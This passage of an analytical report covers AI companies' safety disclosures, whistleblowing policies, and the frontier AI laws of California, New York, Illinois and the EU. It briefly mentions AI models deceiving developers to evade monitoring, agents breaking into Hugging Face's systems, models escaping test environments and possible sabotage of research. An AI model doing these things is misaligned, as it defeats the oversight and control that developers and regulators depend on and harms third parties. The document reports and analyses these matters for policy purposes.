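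The rules on redaction do little about omissions. SB 53 requires a developer to publish only summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of its summary hasn't obviously redacted anything, so it may not have to explain the gap. The law does separately ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction has a similar limit, because it covers text that Anthropic removed from a report but not facts it never included.

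Readers can catch some omissions by comparing a document with what the company promised to publish. OpenAI has committed to reporting results for each danger it tracks, so a system card with no results on cyberattacks would stand out. This comparison can't reveal an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger who recommended an outside review was moderately reassured by the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

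### Whether secrecy mainly protects companies

Critics can argue that companies use safety as an excuse to hide whatever would embarrass them or cost them money. According to a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic wouldn't give members of Congress information they had requested about its cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. The need to keep details from attackers doesn't explain such a refusal well, because Anthropic could have briefed the members in private. Critics can also point to a commercial motive, because when Anthropic redacted METR's November report, it was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

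Anthropic's defenders can point to how much bad news it has published. It disclosed that contractors' chats, almost 133 million exchanges in all, had bypassed its biological filters, and it raised its rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but non-negligible". A company concerned only with its image would probably have withheld this information. Thezvi had doubted that the risk reports would be worthwhile but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it had no duty to disclose.

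Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, also defended the redactions in METR's report. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

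Anthropic has published bad news about itself, which is good evidence that it doesn't hide everything that makes it look bad, but this doesn't justify any particular redaction. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is plausible, but keeping such information secret protects both the public and Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Anthropic would have published the information if only its profits had been at stake. Someone who has read the missing passages can judge this much better. Under its policy, Anthropic already asks its formal reviewers to say publicly whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance, and it could ask the same of METR whenever it cuts a report this heavily.

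## What staff are told and how they can object

Staff at an AI company can compare its safety framework with what the company does. If a developer promises to test each new model before its staff start using it, an engineer on the team knows whether the test took place, while an outsider has to wait for a report that mentions it. The engineer can also refuse to work on a release, resign, or take what she knows to a regulator.

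Companies rely on their staff to speak up. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways it detects safety incidents, with automated monitoring and user feedback. Anthropic says the many employees who receive its unredacted risk reports can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much.

### What three companies promise

Few companies publish their rules for reporting concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has campaigned for them to do so. Of six major developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a policy by December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic's policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a survey response included in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that its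 code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to risk assessments | Safety roadmap for all full-time staff; full risk reports for at least 200 people; a lightly redacted version for staff with regular clearance | On request, a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with limits for very sensitive information | Not covered in Google's code of conduct |
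| Channels | Anonymous or named reports of breaches; an emergency alert system; a forum for suggestions | Ordinary discussion; the Compliance team; an anonymous Integrity Line | Google's general channels and unpublished internal policies |
| Who receives a report of a breach | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | The Compliance team, which can pass it to senior leaders or a board committee | No published procedure for AI safety |
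| Retaliation | Anthropic promises to protect people who report | OpenAI forbids it and may dismiss those responsible | Google's code of conduct forbids it |

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to give employees summaries on request. This gives staff less than Anthropic's risk reports do, because an employee has to know what to ask for and sees only a condensed account.

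Staff may have no protection written specifically for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave three of eight companies a score of 10 for protecting people who report breaches of safety frameworks and similar commitments, and gave the other five 0. Only two companies scored above 0 for protecting people who report suppressed test results or attempts to deceive regulators.

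### One report at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic wrote in its last risk report that it monitors a certain group of AI agents, and an engineer discovers that the monitor has been off for three weeks. This may not break Anthropic's promise, which is either to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or to track and report noteworthy departures, usually in the next report. But the engineer may not know whether anyone is tracking this departure.

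In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally about possible violations. If the answer worries them, they can submit a formal report, either anonymously or under their own names.

When AIWI examined the earlier policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's own behaviour. The engineer can now take a complaint to the officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If it is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. She may need these alternatives because the officer also approves decisions about releasing models and settles how to interpret the policy. Without them, an officer who had approved the agents' use without the monitor would judge a complaint about that decision.

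Anthropic must then investigate the report promptly, correct the problem if it confirms the report, and record its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic rejected. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It "may" also notify the public, so the company could keep a serious breach private.

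Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that chooses some of the company's directors, has no formal role in this procedure. It receives regular briefings on risk reports, but the policy doesn't require anyone to send it the engineer's complaint.

An employee who disagrees with the reasoning in a risk report has a better route to the Trust than one who reports that the company has broken its own policy. The Trust receives internal feedback with each risk report, so it should hear when an employee thinks the company has underestimated a risk, but it may not hear about a policy breach. Anthropic could fix this by giving the Trust the same quarterly update as the board.

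### How OpenAI handles the same complaint

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and interns, and it separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". It classes intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct and lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the person who made the report normally gets an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process isn't a formal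 investigation and sets no deadline for it.

An engineer who knows that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so deliberately. If Compliance treats her report as a safety concern, it could conclude that the right people made the decision to skip it and investigate no further. That fits poorly with the 2025 Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promised to investigate reports of noncompliance.

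OpenAI's reason for the softer process is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. This makes sense for disputes about how much risk to accept, since treating a colleague's judgement as an offence would discourage debate. But an investigator could find out whether a promised test took place, so the reason is weaker in those disputes.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) nevertheless rates the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. The policy replaced a three-page version from 2024, and AIWI found that it wholly or partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. In particular, OpenAI gave Compliance the central role, which eased AIWI's worry that complaints about the company were being handled by lawyers whose job is to protect it. But AIWI couldn't tell how independent Compliance is, and found no way for staff to appeal or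 to go directly to the board's safety committee.

### The right to warn

Internal channels are little help to people who have left, and some former staff had signed agreements not to criticise their employer. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign these non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing, though he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the agreements.

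In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to The Verge Today, they wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement terms, provide a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let staff raise concerns publicly, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

Companies have since met some of these demands. OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy that October, and AIWI's *AI Companies* attributes this to public pressure over the non-disparagement terms. Anthropic now promises not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it does use a non-disparagement clause, people must remain free to disclose that the clause exists. OpenAI's Integrity Line, which opened two months before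 the letter, accepts anonymous reports, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender.

Companies have conceded less on whether staff can speak to the public. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct, and its earlier announcement of its *Raising Concerns Policy* distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Duties of confidentiality remain even after a company ends its non-disparagement terms. A former employee can then call the company reckless, but she may not be free to describe the test results that convinced her, so listeners have to take her word for it.

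Staff in the European Union have somewhat more freedom to raise concerns publicly. According to OpenAI's policy, EU law may protect them if they do so after the company or an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or use a contract or company rule to stop them from reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

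- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the company has violated SB 53.

They can take this information to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not include journalists.

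SB 53 requires large developers to follow their compliance frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of one is reporting a possible violation of the law. Her protection is less certain if the company breaks only its voluntary framework. Anthropic's reporting policy also treats internal reports about breaches of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected, but AIWI couldn't identify the legal basis for this.

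Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. AIWI noticed that OpenAI's January policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though OpenAI may provide both in practice.

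If a company punishes a covered employee, the law makes it easier for her to win in court. Suppose OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher a month after she contacted the attorney general. She would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If she won, the court could also order OpenAI to pay her legal fees.

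SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out contractors and many ordinary staff. A product manager who learned that a release had skipped its safety review would not be covered, because assessing safety risks isn't her job. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, so she has some protection if the company has violated SB 53, and less if its conduct is dangerous but legal.

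SB 53 also does little for staff worried about smaller disasters, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI employees reportedly raised concerns internally because the company had not alerted the police when users described plans for real-world violence to ChatGPT, according to unnamed sources in AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026). If the account is right, their concern was serious, but the danger from a single violent user would usually fall below SB 53's threshold.

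Federal law also has gaps. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they complain inside their company but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SB 53 does protect some internal reports, but only for covered employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect AI workers across the country, but Congress had not passed it as of AIWI's review in January 2026.

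### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Outsiders often can't tell what a change inside a company means unless staff explain it. When Jan Leike resigned as a head of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024, he explained his objection publicly, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had held critical safety roles at OpenAI, was leaving in July 2026 and that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace him. OpenAI also placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. The merger may do that, but it also puts the people who check the models under an executive responsible for building them.

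The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026) repeated the claim in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and concluded that no single team now had a complete view of the risks. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin's article now includes this reply and an admission that her outlet should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

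Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. They disagree partly about whether specialists in different groups are still a team if they have the same boss. For an employee with a concern about a release, the more practical question is whether anyone has the time and authority to combine evidence from all these areas and recommend stopping the release. OpenAI's staff are well placed to answer that, but an employee who gave a reporter internal details to settle the matter could be disciplined for leaking.

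### Whether staff are the strongest check

The argument for relying on staff is that they see more than anyone else, and see it earlier. They can notice a skipped test before a model's release, whereas a regulator may learn of it only after something has gone wrong. They also have some bargaining power, because an AI company can't easily replace its best researchers.

Equity discourages staff from objecting. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at any time, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts if it did. This deterrent is likely to be strongest just before a company goes public, which is also when the company has the most to gain from releasing an impressive model. Shares also give staff a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but a weaker reason to prevent harms that fall on other people or come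 years after the staff have sold.

Loyalty can also discourage staff from objecting. Someone who joined a company because she thought it was more careful than its rivals may fear that a public complaint would help those rivals. She may also trust her colleagues. OpenAI's policy encourages staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was well meant, soundly reasoned and properly debated. That is reasonable advice for most disagreements at work, but well-meaning people can debate a risk thoroughly and still accept too much of it.

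Secrecy limits what each person knows. A biologist may see worrying test results without knowing how well the safeguards work, while the engineer who built the safeguards may never see the results. Security measures can also make people afraid to collect evidence. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". This could catch a thief or a model that sabotages research. But the system might also flag an employee who gathers documents for the attorney general, so Anthropic should explain how it will distinguish whistleblowers from thieves.

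Whistleblowing in other industries gives staff further reason for caution. AIWI cites figures showing that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. A high share is partly to be expected, because most whistleblowers start inside the company, as they did in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, and an employer can't punish someone for a complaint it doesn't know about. Still, AIWI has good reason to advise insiders to speak to an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern.

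Staff are probably the best people to notice when a company breaks a promise, but they are much less able to make the company keep it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the final decision on a report belongs to executives or directors, who can choose to do nothing. Few others will know unless the person who made the report is willing to go outside the company. The public also can't tell whether staff trust the reporting channels. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows, and how satisfied the people who reported were. These figures would reveal no trade secrets. If a company with thousands of employees receives no reports, it may have followed its framework perfectly, or its staff may be afraid to use the channel, and a survey of people who reported couldn't show which explanation is right.

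## What the law makes companies tell regulators

Regulators would learn very little if they relied on employees to risk their careers by reporting problems. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that make AI developers report some of what they know. The three American laws let each developer write its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer must publish them, and the state can sue it for breaking them.

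This design is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). After vetoing SB 1047, a broader safety bill, in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom convened the group that wrote the report. Ziosi and her co-authors explain in their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that companies design the safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise. How much a government can verify depends on what each law requires companies to hand over.

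### Who SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a technology giant counts as large.

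Large developers have most of the duties. A smaller one doesn't need a compliance framework, but it must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies only to large developers. A start-up that trained a very powerful model before it earned much money could therefore fail to report an incident without facing a fine under SB 53.

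The law also covers only disasters that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a person closely directs the model seems to fall outside this definition, however much damage it does.

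California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of who the law covers. The legislature would have to adopt any change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

### What a large developer must publish

A large developer has to write, publish and follow a compliance framework that describes how it approaches ten matters:

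- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting capability thresholds and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
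- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through its internal governance, that all this happens;
- managing the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

This list covers much of the reasoning that a framework should set out, but a developer only has to describe its approach to each item. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could arguably meet the requirement on third-party assessment by writing that it uses outside testers whenever its chief executive thinks they would help. A developer also has to explain its thresholds but not its risk tolerance, meaning how large a chance of catastrophe it is willing to accept.

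A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. The report gives the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

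SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Because the ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, it could cover a launch announcement or an interview. A developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive's sincere belief in an absurd claim about safety would not be enough.

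### What it tells the state in confidence

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer informs the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. Under the final law, the office receives only the summaries and has no express power to demand the full assessments.

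Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
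- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A developer might not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. If agents break into another company's computers, injure nobody and do less than $1 billion in damage, only the rule on deception could require a report. But an agent that escapes its test environment through a security flaw hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The developer could also argue that the break-in didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, which excludes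 many near misses a regulator could learn from.

The month after the attack, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would help a company notice an escape. But in the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI proposes monitoring and stronger cybersecurity and doesn't mention a wider duty to report.

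### What a breach costs in California

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident as required, makes a banned statement or fails to follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. An earlier version of the bill would have set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030.

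The law doesn't specify how to count violations. A company that fails to send one report has probably committed one violation. But if it promised to monitor its agents and left the monitor off for three weeks, a court might count one violation, 21 (one for each day) or one for each agent. The count matters because a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that counts as large.

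### What Europe's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so some models fall under the European law but not the Californian one. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Signing the EU Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

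Under the code's safety chapter, signatories give the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, their full framework within five business days of finalising it. They also give the office a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market, though in some circumstances the report can be up to 15 business days late. They can redact the AI Office's copy of the report only where national security law requires them to.

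The model report must justify the company's decision to go ahead by explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and describing conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The code also requires measurable risk tiers. A European official can therefore look for the connection between a test result and a release decision, which a Californian official may see only in summary.

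The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to people's health. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks that involve the model, so it fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than California's definition does.

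The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act now let it demand documents and information from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the provider to comply with the law, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

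A formal request for information must state its purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission must protect confidential information in the replies. The regulator therefore has much better evidence than the public, and it is hard for the public to judge how well the regulator uses that evidence.

### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its disclosure duties.

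California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but their instructions differ slightly. A developer in California must describe how it "approaches" each topic, while one in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the required frameworks as identical. If New York's officials take the state's different wording seriously, however, they could reject a framework that California would have to accept, though a detailed description of a bad practice would still pass.

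New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also receives the summaries of internal-use risks. Developers need the office's agreement to send the summaries less often than every three months.

Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It identifies the company, its main owners and the people who will answer the office's questions. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day. Filing is closer to registering than to getting a licence, because the law doesn't make approval depend on whether the model is safe.

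The most important power of New York's office is to write rules. It can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, such as what happened after an incident, if it decides this would help safety and transparency. California's office has no comparable power under SB 53. New York could therefore require better evidence without a new law, but its power to add reporting requirements doesn't clearly let it set a maximum level of risk.

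The penalty is up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for each later one. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties ten times as high. As in California, only large developers face these penalties. People who suffer harm can't sue under the act.

### What Illinois adds

Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from 1 January 2027, and must have a compliance framework and undergo audits starting a year later.

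The annual audit is the main difference from the other two states. Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, the developer would hire and pay an auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and could forbid note-taking.

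The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The same version of the bill gives the state's emergency management agency and attorney general access to the redacted report, so a private auditor may see more evidence than the officials who enforce the law.

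An auditor could discover that a developer skipped a promised test. Without an audit, outsiders could learn this only from the developer or a whistleblower. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute, which doesn't specify how strict a framework must be. If a developer promises to stop 90% of attempted misuse and does so, the auditor can report full compliance even if a safe release would require stopping 99%.

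### The four systems compared

The table gives the main differences. The penalties for Illinois come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments. Some of the other Illinois entries come from the engrossed bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Framework; a report with each new model | The same, plus a list of developers that have filed disclosure statements | Framework; model reports; an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
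| What is confidential | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports; reports from covered employees | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | The same as California, plus any unredacted audit report the state holds | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who judges whether the safeguards are good enough | The company | The company, though the state can require more information | The company; the auditor judges compliance | The company first, then the Commission |
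| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as the maximum fines for 1,500 violations in California. A company that size could treat a few California fines as a cost of doing business, and would probably worry more about a judge finding that it had lied about safety.

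Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards stop 98% of attempts to misuse a chatbot for bioweapons, and an official suspects the true figure is lower. In California, the official can read the published summary and anything the developer has filed about internal use. SB 53 doesn't entitle her to the test data or a copy of the model. The attorney general could sue if the figure were misleading, but would first need some reason to think it was.

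In New York, she could propose a rule requiring every large developer to report how it arrived at such figures. In Illinois, she could wait for the next audit, although the auditor might confirm that the test took place without judging its quality. In Brussels, she could ask for the data, and if the answer was inadequate, the Commission could have experts test the model. If they found that the safeguards stopped only 80% of attempts, the Commission could demand better ones or restrict the model's sale. None of the three state laws grants a similar power. DLA Piper (2026) describes them as focusing on transparency and reporting rather than substantive limits on what companies develop and release.

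### Whether a weak framework is good enough for the law

When the law enforces rules that companies write for themselves, the company with the strictest rules takes the greatest legal risk. For example, one developer might promise to have outsiders test every model before its staff use it, then miss one test out of twenty. Another might promise outside testing "where appropriate" and never arrange any. The first would have broken its framework and could owe California $1 million, while the second would probably have complied. The first developer therefore has a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

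Publication creates some pressure for stronger frameworks, because researchers can compare them and a company with a very weak one may lose customers or staff. But Stelling and colleagues gave companies' voluntary frameworks low scores, which suggests that this pressure isn't enough to produce precise promises.

Ziosi and her co-authors defend SB 53 as an answer to what they call an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets governments learn while companies keep the freedom to adjust their methods. This is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute. Ziosi and her co-authors also write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

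The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in the subject. The report's argument doesn't depend on where these people work now, but their jobs are relevant when weighing its defence of letting companies design their own safeguards.

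The defence depends on whether SB 53 produces the right evidence. Its definition of a critical safety incident may miss escapes that injure nobody, which are the best warnings a government could get. The evidence is also hard to compare, because the law lets each developer set its own thresholds and choose its own tests, even though the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the opening findings. If one company reports that its model crossed its biological threshold and another reports that its model didn't, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous.

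On 18 November 2026, California Governor Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

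The state learned about a danger and proposed stronger rules within a year, so one could say "trust but verify" worked as intended, though the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Because reports to the state are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the law gave officials any warning they wouldn't otherwise have had. The first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, may give a partial answer.

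SB 53 could have required every large developer to state its risk tolerance. The evidence dilemma is no reason to leave that requirement out, because it wouldn't lock in any particular test or safeguard, and more evidence can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

The recommendations are not yet law. The California legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. In September, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies. One of their sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law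 requires a developer to have an audit.

### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law governing the safety of frontier AI. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, so the binding American duties come from the states. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws in California, New York and Illinois have effectively become a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate nationwide, including in those states.

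On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that seeks to limit such laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to tell states not to regulate AI while doing nothing federally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard.

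Overriding the state laws outright would take an act of Congress. Wiblin, a podcast host who supports California's plan, has heard in Washington that this is "basically off the table" until the new Congress meets. He considers a court challenge the bigger danger. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A company that supplies the armed forces might therefore be exempt from some of the law's requirements.

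California and New York can let a developer report incidents under a federal standard instead of their own rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and violates the federal standard also violates state law. The engrossed Illinois bill accepts a federal substitute only if it also includes independent audits. Without a suitable federal standard, a developer that has a critical safety incident in January 2027 must report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

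## Explaining changes to a framework

SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their own compliance frameworks, but it lets them rewrite those frameworks. A developer can therefore avoid violating a commitment by removing it first.

A safety framework that never changed would soon stop working. In 2023 Anthropic planned to reassess its models at least every three months. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to run tests often when they could have been improving them. Readers can follow that reasoning and ask whether the tests did improve. Without the explanation, they could only have guessed whether Anthropic had learned something or wanted to save money.

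### The pause Anthropic gave up

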